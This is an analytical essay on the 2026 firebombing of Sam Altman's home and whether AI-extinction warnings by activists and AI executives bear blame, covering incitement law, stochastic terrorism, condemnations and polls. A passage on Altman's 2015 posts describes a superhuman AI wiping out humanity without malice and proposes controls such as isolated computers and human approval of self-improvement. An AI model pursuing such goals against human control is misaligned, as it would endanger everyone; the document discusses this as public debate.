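*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982, arose from a boycott of white-owned stores in a Mississippi county. Charles Evers of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, led the boycott, which began in 1966. In his speeches he talked about breaking the necks of people who ignored it, and warned that the sheriff could not sleep with them at night. Some supporters enforced the boycott with violence and threats, and the merchants sued Evers, the NAACP and many others for lost business.

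The justices saw three possible grounds for holding Evers liable for what other people did. He might have authorized, directed or ratified the violence. His speeches might have been likely to incite lawless action that then followed "within a reasonable period". Or the speeches might have been evidence that he had given specific orders elsewhere. The court found that none applied. With one possible exception, the violence of 1966 came weeks or months after his April speech that year, and the trial judge found no violence after his 1969 speeches.

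The court acknowledged that a "substantial question" would have arisen if violence had followed the strong language. A future plaintiff might cite that statement against someone who warns about AI. The case would be hard to win, because Evers was talking to people who knew which neighbors he meant, and his words were much more threatening than anything Yudkowsky wrote.

The same decision weakens Krishnan's complaint about condemnations, at least legally. A speaker has a legal duty to repudiate someone's violence only if he would otherwise be liable for it. An organization is liable for agents who act with its authority, and for conduct it knows about and specifically ratifies. PauseAI would therefore not have been liable for the fire even if it had said nothing afterward, and a few tags on a Discord account would not make Moreno-Gama its agent.

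A looser rule would affect much more than speech about AI. FIRE warns that Democratic states could then prosecute people for calling politicians who support abortion "murderers", and Republican states could prosecute people for calling Donald Trump a Nazi. FIRE adds that citizens have every right to criticize rhetoric they think is harmful, so a speaker may deserve blame even if the law protects what they said.

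### Stochastic terrorism

Tan's phrase "predictable endpoint" resembles the older idea of stochastic terrorism, which holds that hostile mass rhetoric makes some attack likely although nobody can predict who will carry it out. Popula's *Four Notes on Stochastic Terrorism* (2019) dates the term to around 2010, when it referred to the use of mass communications to stir up lone attackers, whose violence is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this sense, the terrorist is the person who spreads the message. Some people now use the term more loosely for any public demonization of a person or group.

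An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose 10 million people read warnings about AI in a year, and without the warnings each would have a 1 in 100 million chance of attacking an AI executive that year. That gives 0.1 expected attacks a year, or one every ten years. Now suppose the warnings raise each reader's chance by 1 in 10 million. A reader's friends would not notice the change, but across 10 million readers it adds one expected attack a year. If the readers act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year rises from about 10 percent to about 67 percent.

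Nobody could predict who the attacker would be. Even if the whole increase fell on 1,000 unusually troubled readers, each would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking anyone. Police who managed to find and watch all of them would spend nearly all their time on people who would never attack anyone.

The arithmetic is correct, and it counters the common defense that almost everyone who reads doom warnings is peaceful. But it doesn't show that the warnings caused a particular attack. Whether they did depends on how many attacks would have happened without them, as a second set of invented numbers shows.

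| Invented figures for one year | Warnings matter a lot | Warnings matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks without the warnings | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected attacks the warnings add | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected attacks in total | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a given attack is due to the warnings | 91% | 9% |

Both columns imply the same number of attacks, so counting firebombings would not show which is closer to the truth. Warnings might even reduce the number. In a statement that Feiner quotes, PauseAI argued that the alternative to organized, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". If so, a group that frightens people and then gives them a protest to join could prevent more violence than it causes, though nobody has measured either effect.

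A social media user called Tenobrus made roughly this point in a post Zvi quotes, where he dismissed stochastic terrorism as an unfalsifiable term for blaming opponents. He noted that the left had used it against Republicans and the right against people protesting immigration raids. Another user replied with "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", which Henry II of England is said to have asked before his knights killed Thomas Becket. Tenobrus answered that this was plain incitement. He was right to distinguish it from what people call stochastic terrorism, because the knights served the king and knew whom he wanted gone. Yudkowsky's readers don't have to obey him, and in his forecast he doesn't ask them to get rid of anybody.

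The essayist Scott Alexander objects more broadly that the concept of stochastic terrorism would condemn most political criticism. Much of politics consists of accusations such as that a president is destroying democracy or that a company is killing its customers, and these give an unstable listener a reason to attack. The Washington Examiner's *When is political speech incitement?* cites Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman who wrote in 2019 that it was unconscionable for insurance companies to "choose who lives & dies". The article criticizes liberals who accused conservatives of stochastic terrorism but were happy to demonize insurance executives. If people applied the concept evenly, everyone who had harshly criticized health insurers would share the blame for the killing of Brian Thompson.

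The concept also covers true warnings, because the arithmetic does not depend on whether the words are accurate. A chemist who proves that a factory is poisoning a town's water makes an attack on the factory's manager slightly more likely. The proof may even endanger the manager more than a false rumor would, since more people will believe it.

A rule against any speech that puts its subject at risk would protect powerful people from accurate reporting. Hours after the firebombing, for example, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", referring to a long New Yorker investigation of him published days earlier. He later said he regretted calling the article "incendiary". Zvi Mowshowitz thought the article was fair and accurate, and wrote that if it was incendiary, "the facts are incendiary".

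Some writers have tried to narrow the concept. Angove (2024), in *Stochastic terrorism*, argues that commentators have paid too little attention to falsehood and deceit in such rhetoric. If the concept required deceit, it would not cover the chemist, the New Yorker or most doomers. Mowshowitz says he knows of no one who claims to fear extinction from AI without really fearing it, which would make doomers sincerely mistaken at worst.

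Doomers can't settle the question of accuracy just by asserting that they are right, though. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post from just after the attack, calls blaming the AI safety community a "ridiculous double standard", on the ground that the unacceptable risk from AI is "simply a fact". But the risk is a forecast, and many informed people reject it. A critic who thinks the forecast is baseless will not accept that publishing it is like reporting poison in the water.

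elevin11, in *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, agrees with Alexander that the term doesn't work when people use it to trace isolated crimes back to mainstream debate. The essay, which appeared on Substack, would keep the government out of the matter and rely on social pressure, aimed only at people who explicitly endorse violence or say that some group has no right to exist safely. Those who apologize could return to good standing.

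Under this standard, speakers would not be answerable for forecasting extinction, but they would be for the remark about burning down laboratories, if Tan quotes it fairly. People who cheered the firebombing would also be answerable, such as those Angelo found on Instagram and TikTok demanding the suspect's release and writing that he "did nothing wrong". Whether Yudkowsky would be answerable for his sentence about airstrikes depends on whether force by governments counts as violence, which Alioto and Shapira could not agree on.

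### Blame without a call for violence

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1925 that "every idea is an incitement", and that an opinion differs from incitement in the narrower sense only in "the speaker's enthusiasm for the result". Justice William Douglas quoted the passage in 1969, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided the Klan case. Ball's accusation, and Balik's word if he means it literally, hold only if the speakers felt something like this enthusiasm or were at least willing to put up with violence. Krishnan's accusation doesn't depend on either, since he could accept that doomers were horrified by the firebombing and still say that they helped to cause it and should have known better.

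Alioto accepted much of Krishnan's premise but rejected his conclusion. Shapira introduced him as someone who thought Yudkowsky's words had "helped create this moment". During the debate, Alioto said violence was a "likely consequence" of violent rhetoric that people may misunderstand, and he called the consequences of the airstrike policy "perfectly foreseeable". But he said that Yudkowsky bore no culpability "whatsoever" and that responsibility "falls squarely on the person who has violated the law".

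Many people would expect someone who can foresee a harm to bear some of the blame for it. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they never intended, because those deaths were foreseeable. But a drunk driver does the killing himself. A closer comparison is a bartender who keeps serving an obviously drunk customer who is about to drive. Most American states let victims sue the bar in at least some circumstances, so Alioto's rule that only the lawbreaker is responsible is too simple.

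The bartender, however, can see the customer swaying, and another drink does nobody any good. Yudkowsky is not known to have had any dealings with Moreno-Gama, and if his warning is right, the public needs to hear it. Newspapers that report a mass shooting can foresee that someone may imitate it, but few people think they should withhold the news. People generally blame a speaker for a stranger's crime only when the words were also wrong in some other way, such as being careless about the facts or needlessly cruel.

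Alioto made his best point when he said that people like Shapira could see how present-day AI might lead to the end of the world, but not how violent rhetoric might lead to an attack on a house. Shapira called this a stretch and went back to asking what Alioto meant, so he never said whether he thought an attack was foreseeable. It was foreseeable, because Solana had predicted in 2023 that Yudkowsky's article would get someone killed, and a community that specializes in thinking about unlikely disasters had good reason to consider this one.

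Alioto had weaker support for his claim that people could misinterpret the rhetoric and that this "has actually occurred". Near the end of the debate, he said of the suspect's beliefs, "I don't know anything about it." No public evidence ties Moreno-Gama to the TIME article, and his essay on AI risk shows no misunderstanding of the case for extinction. If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama understood the warning but ignored the advice that came with it, and clearer wording would not have prevented that.

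After the attack, Shapira asked himself whether he and others who warn of the danger deserved any blame. He denied it because neither he nor the movement's leaders had ever called for lawless violence. That answers anyone who accuses them of asking for an attack, but it doesn't answer Krishnan, who never made that accusation. Alioto told Shapira, "You have no culpability," so he didn't need to defend himself further.

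Krishnan's charge holds only if doomers could have spoken differently without giving up anything true. That is hard to show, because he objected to the main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A writer can leave out a mention of airstrikes, but the claim that "everyone dies" is frightening however gently it is worded. Zvi Mowshowitz read Krishnan's post as a demand that people stop discussing the danger, and thought this especially unacceptable from a senior official. Krishnan had asked only for "a serious look" and proposed no law. Still, someone who believes the book's thesis could satisfy him only by keeping quiet about it.

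A fairer question is how careful the speakers were. Anyone who tells millions of people that a few companies are about to get them killed has a stronger duty than usual to check the claim and to say how sure they are of it. Yudkowsky has published his reasoning for two decades, and anyone can examine it. Some others have been less careful. Tan complains of p(doom) figures as high as 99.99999 percent, and no forecasting method can support such precision about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

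### What a prudent speaker would change

Speakers who deserve no blame may still have good reason to choose their words differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects the accusation against doomers, tells them that hearing their own rhetoric from a violent person should be "a wake up call". He wants them to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think such statements are accurate. He defends saying that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die, as long as the speaker believes it. He argues that someone who says this is making a claim about cause and effect, not calling anyone a mass murderer.

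If building the machine will kill everyone, and Altman is trying to build it, then he is doing something that will kill everyone, so a reader can easily go from the forecast to calling him a murderer. But "murderer" adds that he means to kill. Most people believe that murderers deserve punishment and that anyone may use force to stop them, so the word implies a justification for violence that a forecast does not.

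Tan objects to Stop AI's statement that OpenAI was engaged in the "attempted murder of everyone", and says that a PauseAI leader wrote of an Anthropic researcher that she "deserves whatever is coming to her". Mowshowitz's advice rules out the first statement and, in spirit, the second. Tan also objects to the book's title and to PauseAI's description of an AI model as a weapon of mass destruction, but Mowshowitz considers both acceptable. Tan, one of the movement's fiercest critics, and Mowshowitz, one of its defenders, thus agree about some of its worst lines, which Stop AI and PauseAI could drop without giving up any of their arguments.

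A useful test is whether the audience needs to know the part of a statement that creates the risk. After the gunfire on April 12, the San Francisco Standard printed Altman's home address and a picture of the house, according to posts that Mowshowitz quotes. Readers could have understood the story without either, whereas a warning about extinction has to mention extinction to be understood.

Speakers also create an avoidable risk when they make an alarming claim in one place and qualify it in another. Alioto complained to Shapira that "Everybody dies" appears in big letters on a book cover, while a reader who wants the subtleties has to search an enormous post on X. He put the post at 50,000 words, which sounds like an exaggeration, but a frightened person is likely to remember the cover and never see the post. Speakers who want such a person to know that an attack would be wrong and would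 save nobody need to say so alongside the frightening claim.

Wes Martin, writing in RealClearMarkets, accepts that concerns about AI deserve discussion but advises against treating every advance as a potential extinction event. Raising the alarm over every new product wears people out and may persuade a few that time has already run out, so doomers could take this advice without softening their view of superhuman AI.

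How much risk of violence a warning can justify depends on whether the warning is true. If warnings add one attack a year, the invented figure used earlier, but also lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, they would save an average of 8,000 lives in a world of 8 billion people. If AI cannot cause extinction, the warnings save nobody and still add the attack. Krishnan and Yudkowsky would therefore disagree about the warnings even if they agreed on how many attacks the warnings cause. The calculation does not justify reckless wording, because a speaker can give the same warning without calling anyone a murderer.

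## Whether the AI companies' own warnings share the blame

Krishnan told doomers to think about what they had helped incite, but the people who run the leading AI companies have issued similar warnings for more than a decade. They have said that AI might end humanity and will put many people out of work. After the firebombing, several journalists argued that these executives had themselves done much to frighten the public, and that Altman was therefore badly placed to ask for calm.

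### What the executives said

In 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI, Elon Musk said of AI, "We are summoning the demon," as Casey Newton recalls in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

Altman gave his fullest warning in two blog posts in early 2015, when he ran Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. A LessWrong user later copied both into *[Linkpost] Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Surviving it, he wrote, "may not be possible". He gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, among those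 who had read his drafts.

His most quoted remark comes from a conference that June. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a dark joke, and people who quote it usually leave out that he said in the same interview that he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research if he were U.S. president.

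Altman was still giving such warnings after ChatGPT made him famous. In a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, he described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. On May 30, 2023, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories from the field.

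The warnings about work were just as public. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had frequently told lawmakers to prepare for job losses, and that he said at a conference that October, "We are really going to have to do something about this transition." In spring 2026, OpenAI warned that AI could shrink the tax base that pays for Social Security and Medicaid, according to Mother Jones (2026). Amodei had written that "Humanity needs to wake up" in a long essay on AI's risks published that January.

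### The case against the executives

Newton calls the violence "morally wrong" and says Altman's old warnings do not mean he deserved it. But he could not see what it would mean to "de-escalate the rhetoric", as Altman had asked. AI executives expect very powerful AI within a few years, and the public increasingly believes them and dislikes the prospect. Newton asks whether people shouldn't be expected to panic, without violence, at some point if AI really might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In his view, the public's disdain for AI was "co-created by the people building the systems", not invented by journalists.

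Newton also criticizes OpenAI's lobbying. Altman wrote after the attack that laws would have to change through the democratic process, but Platformer lists OpenAI's efforts to stop or soften such laws. The company lobbied against a California bill on safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm unless it had acted recklessly or intentionally. Newton concedes that lobbying is part of democracy, but thinks people who can't control AI by voting will grow angrier. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. This is relevant because his examples of lobbying all concern OpenAI.

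Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, says none of the speakers is morally responsible for violence they did not want, but he thinks it is legitimate to ask which words and actions make violence more likely. He mentions that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation. He sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause than the impression that rich people were keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. Moreno-Gama's complaint to Mills that the public had never consented to the risk gives this some support, but the complaint was general and doesn't show that he followed OpenAI's lobbying.

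Gizmodo is much harsher on the executives, writing, "They were the doomers". It treats their warnings as a sales tactic as much as a sincere prediction, and argues that the pitch that AI will take people's jobs is meant for investors, governments and corporate customers. In its account, members of the public who hear the warnings can either dismiss Altman as unserious or believe him and then have to decide what to do about it.

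Malik (2026), in *Eat your words*, explains why AI companies might profit from frightening talk. Without the apocalyptic language, he writes, AI is a very good software product worth perhaps a few billion dollars, not $850 billion. He quotes Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker, who sees a "self-serving paradox" in the industry's claim that the technology is so dangerous that the public must trust the few companies building it.

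The 2015 posts are evidence against the idea that Altman invented the danger to sell something, since he had no AI company to promote then. But he helped start one later that year, and even a sincere fear can help a company raise money.

The Gizmodo essay's own language is also a problem. It says dangerous rhetoric has been out of control for years, then asks whether the government should jail executives "for making terrorist threats". It also recalls the heroine of *Terminator 2*, who decides to kill the researcher behind a murderous AI but finds she can't. The essay doesn't recommend violence, but anyone who thinks the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book incited the attack would have to object to this passage too.

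### Altman's post and the New Yorker article

Altman published his response on the afternoon of April 10. He included a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He conceded to his critics that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified" and that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and he expected a "difficult economic transition" that would need new policies. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he compared the struggle to control AI to Tolkien's ring of power and concluded that nobody should have the ring.

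Altman then wrote that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" so that fewer homes would suffer explosions, real or figurative. Readers disagreed about whom he was addressing. The Decoder took it as a request to the AI industry, whose companies had been quarreling over military contracts, while Muir (2026), in *Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman*, thought he was addressing both sides of the debate. Newton and Malik thought he was telling a frightened public to calm down. If "we" included Altman himself, the charge of hypocrisy is somewhat weaker, though he did not mention his own earlier warnings among the things that should change.

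Altman did cite "an incendiary article" about him as an example. He did not name the magazine, but days earlier The New Yorker had published an investigation of him by Ronan Farrow. It drew on conversations with more than a hundred people and reported that many of his former colleagues did not trust him. Mother Jones said it might be the most thorough look at him yet. Altman wrote that someone had told him the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and "made things more dangerous for me". He said he had brushed this aside and now thought he had underestimated the power of words.

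An editor at the AI newsletter Transformer, apparently Shakeel Hashim, objected on X that Altman was implying that a critical piece of journalism had caused the attack. Wong reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* that Altman then said he regretted some of his wording. Feiner quotes his reply: "That was a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it." Altman attributed it to a tough day. He retracted only an adjective, and his reply did not address whether the article had put him in danger.

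The objection was fair, even if Altman wrote in fright and without sleep. When the subject of an investigation suggests that it led to a firebombing, other editors have to wonder whether accurate reporting on a powerful man will bring the same accusation. Altman did not ask The New Yorker to withdraw anything, but his post prompted one blogger to publish a criticism of the article that the blogger had scrapped the week before. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) says the article contained little new and adds that "The rhetoric around AI is too extreme."

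There is almost no evidence for the link Altman suggested between Farrow's article and the attack. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had spent weeks preparing, but the article had been out for only a few days, and no published evidence shows that he read it. Altman inferred a cause from the order of events, which is a natural mistake for someone who has just been attacked. Anyone who thinks this was unfair to Farrow should also ask for better evidence before blaming a doomer or an AI executive.

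In later interviews Altman criticized his own industry instead. He told the podcaster David Senra that many people building AI had said there was "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they would race ahead anyway. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* makes this sound like more of an admission than it was, because Altman said he had been wrong about how quickly AI would disrupt the software business. Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits* reports that when OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, he told Bloomberg that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits and that OpenAI had done badly too.

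### How alike the warnings are

In 2015, Altman described a machine that kills people without malice, a danger very close to the one Yudkowsky describes. The two men differ mainly in confidence. Altman and the 2023 statement refer to a threat or a risk, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) cites former White House adviser Dean Ball's view that certainty is what makes arguments about extinction likely to stir up violence.

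Ball may be right about the psychology, since a person who expects to survive has more to lose by going to prison. But a person could argue for violence without being certain of doom. A 25 percent chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 2 billion expected deaths, and anyone willing to kill to prevent 8 billion deaths would probably do it to prevent 2 billion. The argument seems bad at either figure, because it does not show that an attack would help.

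The two kinds of warning differ more in whom they blame. Executives tend to blame the technology or a rival. In 2015 Altman wanted rules that would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", and in 2023 he warned that an autocratic government with a lead in superintelligence could do as much harm as an out-of-control machine. Activists blame AI companies, as Stop AI did when it accused OpenAI of attempted murder, and sometimes individuals. Naming a company or person gives an angry reader a target, which a general warning about AI doesn't.

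An executive who says the technology he is building might kill everyone also identifies himself as someone to blame, even if he doesn't mean to. People rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own products, so a frightened reader may find an executive's warning more convincing than an activist's. Moreno-Gama cited executives' predictions in his essay on AI risk, but he said Yudkowsky and others had drawn him to the issue, so the executives probably confirmed a fear he already had.

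In 2015, Altman wanted governments to regulate AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they would work only on computers cut off from any network, and a human would have to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. His plan was much milder than Yudkowsky's, with no general halt or airstrikes.

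The 2023 statement proposed no policy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that this attracted the executives, because the statement advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do. Meyer also reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the omission by saying that longer statements can bury the main message and give people details to object to. Both explanations could be true, since Hendrycks wrote for a wide coalition and the executives had their own reasons to join it.

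A warning may be worse for a desperate reader if it doesn't offer a remedy, such as a petition to sign. The activists do better than the companies in this respect, because PauseAI urges frightened people to call lawmakers and attend protests, while the executives who signed the statement kept building AI. But Moreno-Gama had recommended the activists' remedies to others a few months before he allegedly threw the firebomb.

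### What shared blame would change

Safety advocates who cite the executives' own warnings risk contradicting themselves. If a sincere warning about extinction from Yudkowsky isn't incitement, neither is one from Altman. The same standard is awkward for Lehane, who complained about the consequences of doomers' ideas while working for Altman, who had published some of those ideas himself.

The two could be treated differently if there were proof that the executives did not believe their own warnings. A person who spreads fear to raise money can't claim he was just passing on bad news. But Altman's 2015 posts are evidence of sincerity, and commenters on LessWrong who distrust his company mostly took them as his real view. If he did believe them, the serious complaint is about what he built. That complaint would hold even if he had never spoken publicly, and it wouldn't make his warnings a cause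 of the attack.

If doomers were careless, Altman's having said similar things doesn't excuse them, nor can he excuse himself by pointing to Yudkowsky. In the same way, two newspapers that print the same false accusation have each done wrong, even if a court divides the damages between them.

The executives' own warnings matter more to the question of what caused the attack. When many prominent people issue the same warning, silencing any one of them is less likely to have prevented the attack. A teenager who looked up the dangers of AI after 2023 could have learned of the extinction risk from Altman or Amodei without hearing of Yudkowsky.

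### Anger about jobs and data centers

Some commentators think both accusations misidentify the cause of the violence. The AI Daily Brief says the argument over extinction has "very little to do" with what is driving it, and points instead to economic pain and a sense of inequality. It cites a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* which found that people turn to political violence more because they expect to become poorer than because they are already poor. The study was not about AI, but if its finding applies here, an executive who predicts mass unemployment could do more harm than one who predicts extinction.

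Polls show that many people dislike AI. A Gallup survey released in spring 2026 found that more than half of Generation Z Americans use AI regularly, but fewer than a fifth feel hopeful about it. About a third said AI makes them angry, and nearly half said it makes them afraid (Roytburg, 2026, *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*). A Gallup researcher partly blamed the poor job market. Alex Hanna, who studies AI's social effects, told Roytburg that most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers who were promised something better, and that lumping them in with the "fringe extinction-risk crowd" hides what is bothering them.

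Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to the Deccan Chronicle. That nearly matched the total for all of 2025. These campaigns are more about local costs than extinction. Populists and safety advocates also do not always agree. Hashim reports in *AI populism's safety problem* that safety advocates opposed progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California because the progressives gave little weight to existential risk.

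Fear of superhuman AI extends beyond a fringe, however. Newton cites a survey in which a majority of voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would mostly harm people. The Gallup figures don't show how many of those who feel afraid fear losing their jobs, extinction, or both. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Feiner that talk of an AI apocalypse and chatbots that encourage people's worst impulses have "supercharged" a labor movement worried about disruption.

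None of these polls can explain why one man attacked one house. The AI Daily Brief builds its case partly on the shooting at Ron Gibson's home, where the note was about data centers. But the document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama was about extinction, and he had no objection to chatbots. Comparisons with the Luddites, such as the one in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence, and Nothing Good Will Come of It* (2026), therefore fit the public mood better than they fit him. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) distinguishes the document about extinction from a much broader and less extreme hostility to AI.

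General anger could still have mattered indirectly, because an attacker may be more willing to act if he expects people to cheer, even if most of them are angry about rent and wages and have never worried about extinction. Moreno-Gama had noticed the approval of Brian Thompson's killing, and after the firebombing, an Instagram comment that read "I hope that Molotov is okay" drew 4,631 likes.

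## Condemnations of violence and changes in how people speak

Some people cheered the firebombing, but those best known for warning about extinction did not. Within days, safety groups, OpenAI and local officials had all condemned it. They gave different reasons, and critics soon complained that some had condemned it for the wrong ones.

### Who condemned the attack, and why

Anthony Aguirre made one of the first statements. He heads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, he called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and asked police to pursue whoever was responsible.

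PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack "unequivocally" and wishes Altman and his family safety because everyone deserves to be safe. But most of the statement is about PauseAI itself. It explains how little the suspect had to do with the group and calls critics who used the attack against the movement "opportunistic". An accused organization has to answer, but the statement reads partly as a legal defense.

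Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". In a post that Zvi quotes, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that everyone should be safe at home with their families, whatever disagreements people have with Altman.

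Other safety advocates appealed to a potential attacker's own goals. The AI Daily Brief collected several of their posts. Jeff Ladish, who runs an AI safety research group, begged anyone considering violence as a way to slow AI down not to do it, and added, "There are actual ways to help." David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Soares wrote that politicians would back away because, after a killing, leaders who support the killer's cause feel like "cowards caving to terrorists".

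In a statement quoted by KRDO, a Colorado television station, OpenAI said that society has to get AI right through the democratic process and "a robust debating of ideas". It condemned violence against anyone on any side of the debate, which includes the company's critics. One critic, Gary Marcus, a scientist who often disputes the industry's claims, wrote in a post Zvi quotes that an investor had called for violence against him.

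Each reason for condemning violence is weak with a different audience. An appeal to democracy persuades people who think they still have a say, but Moreno-Gama had complained that nobody would ever let the public vote on AI. The argument that violence hurts the cause can persuade someone like him, but only while he believes an attack would fail. Saying simply that violence is wrong avoids both problems, though it may not persuade someone who has convinced himself that he is acting in self-defense. It is a pity that more speakers didn't give all three reasons, since doing so takes only a few sentences.

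The best evidence that Stop AI sincerely opposes violence dates from before the firebombing. When its cofounder Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. They alerted security staff at the big AI companies, then warned the public that he might be dangerous. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, reproduces the warning and a PauseAI US statement condemning threats of violence. *You can't trust violence* recounts its writer's own calls to AI companies about Kirchner. These warnings are more convincing than a statement written after an arrest because they protected companies the activists consider reckless, at the expense of a fellow activist.

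According to Goldman, Stop AI said on X in April 2026 that it had removed both its founders, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. It added that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

### The complaint that condemnation is not enough

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, found the condemnations from leading campaigners for a pause unconvincing. According to The AI Daily Brief, he compared them to "this is not financial advice", the disclaimer people add before giving financial advice. Tan and an X user called XLR8Harder made the familiar charge that doomers' restraint is only tactical.

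The complaint is fair for some of the posts but not all. Krueger and Soares emphasized the damage to the cause. Aguirre, Covarrubias and Calvin said nothing about tactics, and PauseAI said violence against anyone went against everything it stood for.

Ball's second reason for doubt was that people in the movement kept calling him and others murderers and traitors. He thought this habit was unique to them. Zvi disagreed, since politicians in both parties talk this way about many subjects, but he wanted the habit to end too. Ball is right that it undermines the condemnations, because someone who has spent months calling a man a murderer will have trouble convincing strangers that he is horrified when that man is attacked.

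Marc Andreessen went further, saying that people who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility for violence by their followers, The AI Daily Brief reports. Condemning the violence could not satisfy him, because he considers the preaching itself the offense. American courts would almost certainly reject his claim of legal responsibility.

Several months before the firebombing, and a few weeks after Kirchner's alleged threats, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* called on doomers to change their language. Kirchner had said that almost anything he did would be justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". The movement therefore had months to think about how such statements affect the people who repeat them.

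### Approval of the attack

On Instagram and TikTok, the comments mostly favored the attacker. Roytburg contrasted them with older commentators' sympathy for Altman, and quoted "Based do it again" and "Finally some good news on my feed." A comment asking where to contribute to a bail fund got 3,357 likes, according to The AI Daily Brief. Many people who wrote such comments on Instagram displayed their full legal names, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out, so they evidently did not expect to be ashamed of what they wrote. Some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero and compared him to Luigi Mangione, according to a CNN report summarized in The Week's *AI*.

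Zvi found this the scariest reaction because it came from the general public rather than from people who worry about extinction. He also wrote that the commenters were encouraging what would become the second attack. That claim goes too far, since the April 12 gunfire may have been unrelated to Altman.

Comments are a poor measure of public opinion. People who disapprove of a firebombing have little reason to comment on a post about it, and some of the jokes don't express real approval. A few thousand likes is also a tiny number on a platform with more than a billion users.

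Surveys are better, but they also have problems. The Emerson poll in which 41 percent of voters under 30 accepted the killing of Brian Thompson also found that 68 percent of all voters called it unacceptable. Few of the roughly 1,000 respondents were under 30, so the figure for that group is imprecise. Many respondents were also angry at health insurers and might have answered differently about the head of an AI company.

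Answers to general questions about political violence vary widely with the wording. In September 2025, the month Charlie Kirk was murdered, a Marist poll found that 30 percent of Americans agreed that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track. In a YouGov poll the same month, only 11 percent said that violence is ever justified to achieve political goals. The Marist question brings to mind a country in collapse. But only 19 percent agreed when Marist asked the same question in April 2024, so some of the increase is probably real. Robert Pape, who studies political violence at the University of Chicago, has also recorded growing tolerance of violence against officials and corporations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

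Few actual threats have been recorded so far. The same article cites the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton-based research group, which found at least six cases in one year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI or data centers.

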